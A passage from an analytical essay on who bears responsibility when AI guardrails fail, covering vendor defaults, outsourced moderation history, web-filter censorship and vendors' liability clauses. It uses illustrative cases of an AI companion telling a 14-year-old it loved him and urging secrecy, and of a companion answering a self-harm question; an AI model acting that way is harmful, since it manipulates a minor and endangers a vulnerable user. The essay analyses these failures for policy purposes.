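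OpenAI's teen-safety policies, which include the rule on romantic roleplay that the companion app lacked, are templates of this kind. Developers can ignore them, so they aren't a floor in the sense used here, although Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on them, said they help set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". They cover six topics, none of which is self-harm as such. OpenAI calls them a starting point, says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies, and argues that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. That last claim is doubtful for a small team that has never dealt with self-harm or grooming, which is presumably why OpenAI wrote the templates.

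Vys, which designs child-safety measures, worked with Zentropi on a policy for teenagers' posts about suicide and self-harm. Vys' *Part 1* describes how the policy sorts posts into four zones, from immediate removal to no restriction, with separate versions for ages 13 to 15 and 13 to 17. Under the younger version, the platform removes posts about active suicidal thoughts. Under the older one, it leaves them up behind a warning and keeps them out of feeds and search results. Vys concedes that the evidence was incomplete and that it chose caution for younger teenagers, accepting the removal of some posts that might have helped them. A platform that adopts the policy also adopts these judgements, probably without having considered them.

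Other tools draft a rule at the customer's request. Check Point's assistant asks a question if the scope of the request is unclear, and it runs initial tests on the rule it writes. The customer can inspect the rule and submit more tests before using it. If a test fails, the assistant proposes new wording or a new threshold and explains the trade-off. Clavata, now Moonbounce, offers a similar tool that drafts a label in the company's policy notation and helps the customer test and refine it.

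These checks are useful, but they tend to catch errors in the rule that the customer asked for. An assistant that misunderstands the request may well write tests that repeat the mistake. At Check Point, a customer's rule based on meaning has a threshold of Low, Medium or High. The default is High, the least sensitive setting, which flags the fewest borderline messages. The company's own detectors, by contrast, start at their most sensitive level.

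Sometimes the software contributes more than the customer does. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes using Zentropi's tool to build a detector for requests to undress people in photographs. Willner, a co-founder of Zentropi, supplied a description and some examples and had a working version in about an hour. The detector also caught many subtler requests that Willner had not specified. Willner had not tested it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse on one.

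Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, with a system that takes a short description of a subject, searches the web, and turns what it finds into a complete, indexed moderation policy. A tool like this might have helped the companion app's operator by finding known harms of companion apps that nobody in the office had considered.

When the assistant drafts a rule, it seems fair to attribute the rule's purpose to the customer, who asked for it and approved it. The wording, however, comes from the vendor's software. If a customer asks for a rule against financial advice and the assistant writes one that ignores tips about cryptocurrency, the software made the mistake and the customer failed to notice it. How much blame the customer deserves depends on whether the omission was visible in what it approved. Omissions in ready-made detectors usually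 aren't visible. Check Point updates its detectors daily, according to its *AI Guardrails*, so what "content moderation" covers can change after the customer ticks it. Google, by contrast, doesn't update the adjustable filters of a model it has already released.

### Do operators keep the defaults?

The defaults matter mainly if operators leave them in place. Psychologists have studied how defaults affect choices, but mostly in individuals. Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. (Columbia Business School's summary gives a range of 0.63 to 0.68.) An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three quarters. The results varied a great deal across studies, and some found no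 benefit.

Later work has made the average look less reliable. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", techniques such as defaults, reminders and labels. They found no remaining evidence of an overall effect after correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results. Because the collection mixed these techniques, it is weaker evidence about defaults than about nudging in general.

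*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) is more directly relevant to guardrails. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, defaults influenced people who decided quickly but had little or no effect on those who took longer. A programmer who has to launch a chatbot by Friday is in the first group. The paper also describes an earlier study of organ donation, in which 82% agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% when it wasn't. When participants had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, so requiring a choice avoided nearly all of the drop caused by the default of not donating.

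Cloud storage provides evidence from companies. In April 2023 AWS made two protective settings the default for all new "buckets", the containers in which customers store files. One of the settings blocks public access. They had previously been the default only for buckets created through AWS's web console, and customers who want a public bucket now have to configure it deliberately, as InfoQ (2022) reported. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* later found such a block on 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. On Azure, where Microsoft made a similar change for accounts created after November 2023, the share of storage containers that were effectively public fell from 5% to 2.6%.

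Datadog thinks growing awareness of the problem also contributed, and there was no comparison group. Its AWS figure includes old buckets, which the change did not affect, so it probably understates how many customers kept the new default. Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that the use of these blocks was levelling off by 2025. A better default for new customers can leave existing ones exposed for years.

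The comparison with guardrails is imperfect, because a private bucket rarely inconveniences anyone. Check Point's L4 interrupts real users, which gives the operator a reason to change it at once, and an operator in a hurry may go straight to a lenient level. Google's default, "Off", causes no false alarms, so nobody has a reason to look at it. I expect operators to be much more likely to keep "Off" than L4.

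### Should the vendor have the last word?

Defaults don't stop an operator that knows about a harm and chooses to allow it, because that operator will decline the template and switch off the default. Willner's example is Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok let people make sexualised images of real people on a large scale. Willner writes that xAI did "essentially nothing about it until forced", and argues that because tools to stop such requests now exist, platforms that fail to stop them have decided not to. Willner sells one of those tools, but the argument doesn't depend on how well it works.

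An operator that dislikes a vendor's policy can buy from a competitor, but the people in those photographs never agreed to anything and have no such choice. This is the best reason for a floor, and it also applies to children using a companion app, who can't be expected to check which harms its makers left out of their rules.

A vendor's minimum rules bind only its own customers. An operator that objects to them can switch to a service without them or download a free model. xAI builds its own models and doesn't need to buy a guardrail at all. A strict vendor might therefore lose the customers that most need its rules.

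Floors can also obstruct people trying to prevent the same harm. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a medical agent meant to recognise signs of self-harm and call special tools. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the agent sometimes ignored its instructions or stopped before finishing. Elhanafy was told that customers could not fully disable the filters, and was advised to run a separate classifier first and send risky messages straight to the tool, bypassing the model. The filter may not have caused every failure, since models also ignore instructions for other reasons, but the developer could not turn it off to check.

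A vendor's definitions can also be odd. Microsoft's scale lists historical references to the Holocaust, even without endorsement, as an example of medium-severity violence, which the default blocks. It also lists history among the safe contexts, so a company that teaches history would have to test whether the filter blocks such references. If it does, the company can set the filter to block only high-severity content without Microsoft's permission. It could not do so if Microsoft required customers to block medium-severity content. Microsoft trained and tested these text filters specifically in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a fixed rule could make more mistakes in a Swahili app, and its operator could not correct them.

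These objections are much weaker against a ban on sexual material involving children, which hardly any operator has a legitimate reason to produce. They are strongest for self-harm, where a crisis service, a novelist and a companion app need different rules. Vys warns that simply removing self-harm content can discourage teenagers from seeking help. A sensible floor would therefore be narrow and have an exemption process that new customers can use. The vendor would leave contested subjects to defaults.

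### The boy and his companion

These services' defaults might not have protected the 14-year-old whose AI companion said it loved him and asked him to keep the relationship secret. Check Point's default wouldn't have applied, because the operator had its own policy. Even if it had applied, L4 makes the existing detectors more sensitive without adding a rule about romance with minors. Google's adjustable filters would have been off, and its fixed protection for children might not cover affectionate messages with no sexual content. On Amazon's service, the operator would have had to write the rule itself.

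Microsoft's floor comes closest, because its scale for sexual content lists child grooming at high severity, which an ordinary customer can't unblock. But the scale also lists mentions of romantic relations as safe, and "I love you" looks like one of those unless the filter has the boy's age and the earlier messages. Microsoft says that when the filter checks what a user has written, it looks for these harms in the latest message. The boy had given his age weeks before, so the filter would quite possibly have let the conversation through.

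Without a floor, the failure in the boy's case was due to a missing rule, which the operator had left out. If the vendor had set a floor against grooming, the failure would have been a misapplied rule, and the fault would have been in the vendor's own rule and software. A floor therefore makes the vendor responsible for more failures, which may be one reason vendors include few rules in their floors.

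A vendor could reduce the gap and still leave the decision to the customer. During setup it could ask whether children might use the product and, if so, add a rule against romantic roleplay with them unless the operator expressly declined it. The organ-donation result suggests that making people choose can work nearly as well as choosing for them. A hospital could decline a rule it had good reason to avoid, and the vendor would know the omission was deliberate. The companion app would still have to pass the boy's age to the guardrail.

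## What happened when content moderation vendors enforced their clients' rules?

Social media companies were paying outside firms to apply their rules long before anyone sold guardrails for chatbots. A platform such as Facebook wrote the policy, and firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and Sama hired people to read posts and decide which ones broke it. A smaller industry sold software that blocked websites by category, and some government customers used it for censorship. In both industries the customer chose the rules and a vendor enforced them, so their history gives some idea of who is held responsible for the results.

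Some people who worked on Facebook's content moderation now run AI guardrail companies. Dave Willner, the co-founder of Zentropi, was one of Facebook's original moderators and helped write its earliest content policies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk he gave in 2024. Brett Levenson, who runs Moonbounce, worked on enforcing Facebook's rules a decade later.

### How rules and scores passed between client and vendor

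*The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 report for The Verge, describes how Cognizant's reviewers in Phoenix, Arizona, applied Facebook's rules. Facebook supplied its public guidelines, a more detailed internal version, and a document of about 15,000 words that settled questions the guidelines left open. It also sent new guidance during breaking news. Reviewers had to keep up with all of this, and they got full credit for removing a post only if they also chose the right reason.

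Each week Cognizant's auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of each reviewer's decisions, and Facebook's own staff rechecked some of the auditors' work. The accuracy scores went to Facebook, and the target was 95%. A reviewer who disagreed with an auditor could argue to get the point back. One auditor told Newton that reviewers had tried to intimidate him into changing his rulings and that he had started bringing a gun to work.

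A sample of 50 is too small for a target like that. A reviewer who is right exactly 95% of the time would still have failed in about 46% of weeks by chance, because three errors in a sample of 50 bring the score down to 94%.

The score also measured only whether reviewers agreed with Facebook's interpretation of its own policy, so a reviewer who applied a bad rule as Facebook intended was still marked correct. The guardrail tests similarly measure agreement with a written policy.

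Users appealed to the platform even when a contractor's employee had made the decision. Since 2020 some users have been able to appeal further to the Oversight Board, which Meta (Facebook's parent company) funds and whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow. A case the Board decided in December 2021 shows how hard it can be to say which decision is correct. A user in Ethiopia had claimed that Tigrayan civilians helped commit atrocities. Two reviewers on Meta's Amharic-language team in turn judged the post to be hate speech. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that both reviewers had been wrong and restored the post. The Board then ordered Meta to remove it again, under the rule against incitement. An audit based on Meta's reversal would have counted the removal as an error by both reviewers, even though the Board later upheld it.

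### Levenson's coin flip

Levenson gave a much lower estimate of reviewers' accuracy in a TechCrunch interview of April 3, 2026, reposted as Powered by AI's *The Facebook insider building content moderation for the AI era* (2026). He said reviewers had to memorise a 40-page policy that had been machine-translated into their language. They then had about 30 seconds per flagged item to decide whether it broke the rules and what to do about it, such as blocking it, banning the user or limiting its spread. Levenson said their decisions were "slightly better than 50% accurate".

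Levenson's word is the only support for the figure. Checking it would require knowing which decisions Facebook sampled, in which languages, and who determined the right answers. Levenson was in a position to see such data. Amplify Partners, which invested in his company, says he was the technical lead on all of Meta's "business integrity" work and had 500 people reporting to him by the time he left. But he now sells a replacement for the process he criticised, and Amplify Partners profits if people buy it.

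Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had given a very different figure in 2018, writing that reviewers made the wrong call in more than 10% of cases. The two claims may be compatible. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges whether a post breaks the rules 80% of the time, and in those cases chooses the right response 65% of the time. The reviewer then gets both right in 52% of cases. That would be poor, but better than guessing, because someone who chose at random between leaving the post up and applying one of Levenson's three penalties, with all four options equally likely, would be right only 25% of the time.

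The uncertainty matters because Meta now measures its AI against these reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026, and that Meta planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports. If people are wrong 10% of the time, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7%. If people are wrong nearly half the time, as Levenson says, the AI is still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

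Meta staff told the Guardian that the company's moderation AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that the system is dysfunctional. The AI rollout has already led to layoffs, "especially among external contractors", according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

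### Who took the blame for wrong decisions

When moderation failed badly, the public blamed the platform. In 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook had outsourced much of its review of Burmese posts to Accenture, which ran the work from Kuala Lumpur under the name Project Honey Badger. Reuters found more than a thousand posts and comments attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims still on the site. Later that year Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Hardly anyone asked Accenture for a similar admission, although its contract with Facebook was worth about $500 million a year in 2021, according to The New York Times.

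A current lawsuit in Kenya over posts that Facebook left up follows the same pattern. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported posts to Facebook before the killing. According to the lawsuit, as Time magazine described it, Facebook told him eight days after his father died that it had removed one of them.

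In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, the former Amnesty International researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, petitioned Kenya's High Court. They accuse Meta of amplifying hateful posts and moderating them too slowly or not at all. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, they want Meta to hire enough reviewers who know the region and its languages, and to create a restitution fund of 1.6 billion. AP reports that moderators sought $1.6 billion in a separate case, so one of the two sources may have confused the cases.

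The allegations go well beyond reviewers' mistakes. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, a commentary on the case, that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would have hurt its user engagement metrics. Local organisations that Meta had recruited to report dangerous posts said it was complacent about their warnings. If this is right, much of the failure was in enforcement. People had identified the posts as dangerous, but Meta, which controlled the response, chose a weak one or none, and a contractor could not have changed that even by applying Meta's rules perfectly.

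Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it isn't registered there. The High Court disagreed in April 2025, holding that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Sama was running a review centre for Meta in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. The main claims have not gone to trial. The case was due back in court on November 12, 2026, for Meta's arguments against an application to add new evidence.

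### Who paid for the harm to reviewers

Reviewers have had more success in court. Selena Scola, who reviewed posts for Facebook through a staffing firm, sued in California in 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Two other moderators joined the suit, and a judge gave final approval to a $52 million settlement in July 2021, as the plaintiffs announced in *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (PR Newswire, 2021). The settlement covered more than 14,000 people who had worked for Facebook's vendors in four states, according to Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*. The average was about $3,700 each before legal fees, but people with a diagnosed condition could claim far more.

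The money came from Facebook, which had not employed these people. Facebook also agreed to have its vendors provide counselling at every American site that moderated for it, and to give reviewers at those sites tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. Facebook could evidently set working conditions at its contractors when it had a reason to. But it did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court decided whether a client owes a contractor's staff a safe workplace.

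The Kenyan courts have come closer to deciding who is responsible. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to end its moderation work with Sama, and more than 200 people faced losing their jobs. Platformer's *Another Facebook content moderation company quits the business* reported Sama's exit from moderation "amid worker unrest and a lawsuit". In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued, alleging that the redundancies were unlawful and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

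Meta replied that it did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 a judge of the Employment and Labour Relations Court provisionally held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. The judge looked at who controlled the work rather than at the employment contract. According to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*, the judge called Meta the "owner of the digital work of content moderation" and ordered both companies to keep the moderators in their jobs until a full hearing.

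The moderators have gained little from the ruling so far. Talks with a mediator failed in 2023, and that December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that the labour court had no jurisdiction. According to the German broadcaster DW, Meta said it required its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, and Sama said it had followed local labour law and offered mental health services.

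In April 2026 the labour court, which had by then joined the two cases, summoned a Meta director and Sama's witnesses for cross-examination. The petitioners say the director's sworn statement was misleading, including its claim that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The parties were then waiting for a hearing date. The dispute was still unresolved in November, when a campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). Thirty more former moderators have filed a separate claim against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according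 to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### Where European law puts the duty

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) places the duties of content moderation on the provider of an online service. It defines moderation as something the provider does, "whether automated or not". A platform must explain its rules, apply them carefully and fairly, and give users reasons when it removes their posts. Platforms other than small companies must also offer an internal complaints process in which qualified staff supervise the decisions, so they can't leave complaints entirely to software. They must also publish reports that include the error rates of their automated tools.

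The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits and assess the risks their services create. A platform that breaks the Act can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act doesn't put these duties on the contractor. If Accenture's staff wrongly remove a post from Facebook, the user complains to Facebook, and a regulator that finds a systematic problem acts against Facebook. Regulators can demand information from the contractor, as from any other business that may know about a suspected breach, and can fine it up to 1% of its turnover for refusing or giving false answers. A platform may try to recover its losses from the contractor, but that depends on their contract, and the user would get none of the money.

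A good argument for this arrangement is that the platform can fix most problems, since it writes the policy, sets the reviewers' targets and decides how much to spend. Users also know whom to complain to. But a contractor that cuts corners has little to fear directly from the regulator, and the platform may be slow to notice because the contractor produces many of the figures the platform uses to judge it.

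### When the client was a censor

Web filters work more like guardrails. The vendor keeps a large database of websites sorted into categories such as pornography or gambling. The customer, which might be a school, an employer or a national internet provider, chooses which categories to block and can add its own list of addresses. The vendor keeps sorting new websites and sends the results to its customers' machines.

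Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spent years finding out where governments were using such products. Its researchers scanned the internet for machines identifiable as a particular vendor's equipment, then ran tests inside the country to see which sites people could open. In 2013 they and their colleagues published a way to connect a vendor to the blocking. They created new websites, submitted only some of them to the vendor for classification, and waited a few days. If only the submitted sites then became unreachable in a country, that country's filter must have been using the vendor's updates. The test confirmed that Netsweeper, a Canadian product, was used in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

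*Planet Netsweeper*, Citizen Lab's 2018 report, identified Netsweeper installations in 30 countries and examined ten closely, including Bahrain, Pakistan and Sudan, where internet providers were blocking political criticism, news and religious content, among other things. Governments had presumably asked for much of this, and some of it needed custom lists. But Netsweeper also supplied a ready-made category called "Alternative Lifestyles", which let a government block the non-pornographic websites of gay rights groups and HIV-prevention organisations with a single setting. The report also found that Netsweeper had misclassified harmless websites as pornography, including that of the Christian Science Monitor, an American newspaper. Because of this error, which was entirely Netsweeper's, a country that meant to block only pornography would also have blocked the newspaper.

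In 2011 Citizen Lab and others found filtering machines made by Blue Coat, a Californian company, in Syria, which was under American sanctions. Blue Coat first denied selling anything to Syria, then acknowledged that at least 13 of its machines were there. It said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for a ministry in Iraq. The machines had been sending automatic status messages back to Blue Coat, but the company told the Wall Street Journal that it didn't monitor where such messages came from.

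In 2013 Citizen Lab's *Planet Blue Coat* located 61 Blue Coat filtering machines and 316 of the company's traffic-management machines around the world, some on government networks in countries known for censorship. Finding a machine doesn't prove that anyone is censoring with it, since universities and businesses use the same equipment. A second report that year found more Blue Coat machines in Iran, Sudan and Syria.

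### What the filter vendors answered for

The penalties in the Blue Coat affair were for exports to Syria and had little to do with censorship. The American government restricted exports to a person and a company in the Emirates that it connected to the shipments, and in 2013 the Dubai distributor agreed to pay $2.8 million for selling the machines to Syria without an export licence. The distributor would not have been fined if a government that was not under sanctions had bought the machines and blocked the same websites.

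In 2015, Citizen Lab published a report on the use of Netsweeper in Yemen, where the Houthi movement had taken control of the main internet provider and expanded political censorship. Netsweeper responded by suing the University of Toronto and Citizen Lab's director for defamation, seeking 3.5 million Canadian dollars. It dropped the case a few months later, in April 2016.

Publicity did more than the law to change what Netsweeper sold. Around the start of 2019, the company withdrew its "Alternative Lifestyles" category after rights groups campaigned against it. A government could still add the same websites to its own list, but it would have to find them and keep the list up to date.

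An earlier case in Yemen suggests that a vendor's refusal has limited effect. In 2009 the American filter company Websense stopped supplying updates to Yemeni internet providers after researchers reported that the providers were using its product for state censorship, which Websense's policy prohibited. By early 2011 Yemen's main provider was using Netsweeper. Websense had in effect enforced a minimum standard and lost the customer to a company that didn't have one, and Yemenis were no freer to read the news. But the refusal caused the provider some trouble and showed that a vendor could find out what a customer was doing and stop helping.

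### What carries over to guardrails

Customers decided what counted as a violation for both moderators and filters, and in moderation they got most of the blame. This suggests that operators will get most of the blame when a guardrail fails, but the Kenyan judge's reasoning would not fully apply to them. Meta supplied both the rules and the software that Sama's staff used. An operator that buys a guardrail writes the rules, but the vendor supplies the software and often defines the categories the operator selects. A court that asked who controlled the work would find that both did. If the vendor's own category is wrong, the operator seems no more to blame than a school that bought the filter that misfiled the newspaper.

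A vendor with many customers can also notice things that no single customer can. Netsweeper could have counted how many national providers had ticked "Alternative Lifestyles", and Blue Coat was receiving messages from Syria. A guardrail vendor with 30 companion apps as customers could compare their policies, without reading anyone's conversations, and see that 25 have a rule against romantic talk with minors. It could then warn the other five. The Blue Coat affair gives reason to doubt that vendors will look unless somebody makes them, since a company is harder to excuse if it knew about a problem than if it never checked.

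The biggest difference is that a person no longer reads each message. A guardrail can check a message in under a second, compared with Levenson's figure of 30 seconds for a human reviewer, so it can block a reply before the user sees it. But a reviewer at Sama who read the messages that the companion character sent to the 14-year-old would probably have been alarmed, even if the policy didn't cover them, and might have told a supervisor. Motaung took his objections to the press and then to court. Human review had its limits, as the scoring system in Phoenix rewarded reviewers for following the policy, and Meta's local partners in Ethiopia say that the company was complacent about their warnings. Still, reviewers could object. With a guardrail, nobody can do so unless the operator or the vendor pays people to read a sample of the conversations that passed.

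Reviewers were also the people with the clearest legal claims. The $52 million in California went to people the work had harmed, and two of the three Kenyan cases are about how Meta and Sama treated their workers. Replacing reviewers with software spares people a great deal of misery, but it also removes insiders who knew how the system worked and had a reason to sue. The remaining people with a reason to sue are users and outsiders hurt by a wrong decision, and they usually know much less about the system. The boy's parents, for example, might never learn that the app had a guardrail.

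Their case against the operator might still be stronger than Abrham Meareg's case against Meta, which concerns how Facebook spread other people's posts about his father and why it left them up. In the companion app, the operator's own product wrote the messages, so the operator can't easily describe itself as a host that failed to catch someone else's words. Its guardrail is more like a safety check on its own product than like a moderator. The vendor, however, wrote neither the messages nor the policy, and in content moderation that was usually enough to keep the contractor out of the argument over wrong decisions.

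## What do vendors' contracts promise, and whom do they make pay?

A guardrail vendor can use its contract with the operator to settle much of a dispute over a harmful message in advance. A small operator usually accepts the vendor's standard terms by opening an account. In those terms, the vendor typically disclaims any warranty, meaning it doesn't promise that the product will work. It also caps its liability, the amount it would owe the operator if something went wrong. Each side may also give the other an indemnity, a promise to pay the other's losses from specified claims.

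### Guardrails AI's terms, clause by clause

Guardrails AI sells a platform for building guardrails and testing chatbots. Under its *Terms of Use* (2025), the company supplies the platform "as is" and doesn't promise that it will meet the customer's needs or be free of errors. Nor does the company warrant the accuracy of "outputs", which are whatever the platform produces from the customer's data and would include a verdict that a message is safe. The customer is "solely responsible" for its use of outputs.

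A customer that sues anyway can normally recover no more than its fees for the twelve months before the incident, and its own liability has the same limit. Neither side can recover indirect losses, such as lost profits and "personal or property damage". There are exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and a few other things. The most important exception is for indemnities, because the two sides' indemnities differ so much.

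Guardrails AI will pay if somebody sues the customer claiming that the platform infringes an American patent, copyright or trade secret. The customer will pay if somebody sues Guardrails AI over the customer's use of the outputs, as a user might after being hurt because the guardrail passed a dangerous reply. During a trial period, the vendor's promise to pay doesn't apply, but the customer's does.

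Some of the clauses fit a guardrail badly. The customer promises that the data it submits won't be "deceptive, obscene, pornographic or unlawful", and must cover claims that arise from breaking that promise. But operators buy guardrails to check for such messages. The customer is also solely responsible for the accuracy of its inputs, which the contract defines to include "any Validators", the platform's checks for particular risks. Read literally, this makes the customer responsible for mistakes in checks that Guardrails AI built. A court might well reject this reading, because the same section makes the inputs the customer's exclusive property, and the company can't have meant to give away its own software.

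Oddities like these may be left over from ordinary software contracts. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, told the trade publication Reworked that AI liability clauses come from standard contract terms for business software. Vendors have mainly made the disclaimers about outputs more explicit. Courts have not yet tested the clauses against specific facts.

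### How other vendors' terms compare

White Circle's customers write their own policies. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer promises that these policies will be ethical and transparent, and that it will design them to reduce the risk of harm and review them periodically. The customer "remains solely responsible for their design, implementation, and effects" and must cover any claim against White Circle that is based on them. The terms cap White Circle's own liability at six months' fees, less anything it has already paid the customer for earlier claims, but they don't cap the customer's liability.

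Unlike Guardrails AI, White Circle spells out that its terms don't limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. An operator that had compensated an injured user could argue that the cap doesn't apply if White Circle's negligence let the message through. White Circle could reply that the operator is claiming for lost money, not for an injury.

White Circle also expects customers to evaluate the accuracy of its verdicts, including by human review, but prohibits them from using the service for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" of competing or related products. An operator can test White Circle alone but might break the contract by running a competing guardrail on the same messages, which would be the best way to tell whether it bought the right one.

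Hive sells AI models for moderating content. Under its *Terms of Use* (2025), Hive's total liability to a customer is $100. The customer covers any claim related to its use of the service and releases Hive from all claims, including those for personal injury and death. Hive also advises customers "to refrain from relying on Hive Services", even though it sells safety checks. A separate customer agreement overrides these terms where the two conflict, so Hive's larger customers may have much better terms.

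The AWS customer agreement (2026) follows the same pattern. AWS supplies its services "as is" and caps its liability at twelve months' payments for the service at fault, so a customer that spends millions on storage but very little on filtering may recover little if the filter fails. The customer must cover third-party claims arising from its own or its users' use of the services. AWS defends the customer only against claims that the services infringe intellectual property.

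An often-repeated figure is that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. It appears to come from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, but doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample. Caps are also common among online software vendors in general, at 81%. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product complies with its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts.

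### A $5 million claim under a $60,000 contract

Suppose the companion app's operator pays $60,000 a year for its guardrail. The operator's policy bans the reply to the woman who asked "how many?", but the guardrail misjudges it and lets it through. She acts on the answer, survives with lasting injuries and wins $5 million in court.

If she sues only the operator, the operator pays her and then tries to recover the money from the vendor. To do so, it must find a promise that the vendor broke, which is difficult when the vendor sold the service "as is". If it succeeds, the cap limits how much it can recover.

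| Vendor's terms | Most the operator could normally recover | What the operator still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | $60,000 | $4,940,000 |
| White Circle | $30,000 | $4,970,000 |
| Hive | $100 | $4,999,900 |
| AWS | $60,000 | $4,940,000 |

The table assumes that the operator pays in even instalments and that the whole fee is for the service at fault. White Circle's figure could be higher if its exception for negligent injury applies, and Guardrails AI's could be higher if it was grossly negligent. The true figures could also be zero, because all four vendors exclude indirect losses and would probably argue that the operator's payment to a user is an indirect loss. If no exception applies, the operator bears at least 98.8% of a loss that the vendor's software could have prevented.

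Now suppose she sues the vendor and wins the $5 million. Whether someone who signed no contract can do that is a separate question of law. Under the terms of Guardrails AI, Hive or AWS, the vendor could make the operator pay all of it. The cap wouldn't limit what the operator owes, because Guardrails AI and AWS exempt indemnities from it and Hive caps only its own liability. Even if a court assigned $3 million to the operator and $2 million to the vendor, the operator would end up paying both shares.

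White Circle's indemnity is narrower, so the reason for the failure matters. The boy's parents would be complaining about a rule the operator never wrote, and White Circle could say that their claim is based on the customer's policies. In the woman's case the software failed despite a correct policy, so the operator has a good argument that it owes White Circle nothing. White Circle might then turn to another clause, under which the customer covers claims that its material contains "illicit content", because the companion's dangerous reply was part of the material the operator submitted for checking.

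An indemnity is also worth only what the operator can pay. If the companion company could raise $500,000 before going bankrupt, the vendor would have to pay the other $4.5 million, because the woman never agreed to the cap. A vendor with many small customers therefore has a financial reason to care what their policies leave out, even if its contract makes them solely responsible for those policies.

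### What the sales page promises

Vendors are more confident in their advertising. On its sales page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS says the product's safeguards help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. AWS also advertises a feature that identifies correct answers with "up to 99% accuracy".

"Up to" sets a maximum, so a filter that caught half of the harmful content would be consistent with the claim. On that page, AWS doesn't describe the test behind the 88% or give a false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, where 500,000 messages a day broke the policy, even a filter that caught 88% would miss 60,000 of them. A customer also couldn't easily rely on the number in a dispute, because the AWS customer agreement replaces all earlier "representations", a term that would normally include statements on a sales page.

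In its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), AWS commits to using commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available for a set percentage of each month. A filter could meet that target even if it gave the wrong answer to every request.

AWS divides security work between itself and its customers under what it calls shared responsibility. According to its *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles "security of the cloud", meaning the infrastructure that runs its services. Customers handle "security in the cloud", and their responsibilities depend on the service they use, the sensitivity of their data and the laws that apply to them. This division suits file storage well, because AWS guards the data centre and the customer decides whether its files are public.

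The division of responsibility, in which Amazon secures the infrastructure and the customer configures the services, suits a content filter less well. A missing rule or a filter left in a trial setting is the customer's responsibility, because the customer agreement makes the customer responsible for "properly configuring" the services. But if the infrastructure is secure, the settings are correct and Amazon's filter still misses an insult, the mistake falls under neither party's responsibilities. The disclaimer and the indemnity then leave the customer with the cost.

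Microsoft gives its customers more specific duties. Its 2025 code of conduct for AI services requires them to put strong controls on inputs and outputs and to test their applications continuously. It also prohibits chatbots that are romantic or used for romantic purposes. If the boy's companion had run on Microsoft's services, its operator would have breached its contract even though its guardrail policy had no rule about romance. Microsoft could cut off the operator's access for that breach, but the code offers nothing to the boy or his parents.

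### When a vendor does promise to pay

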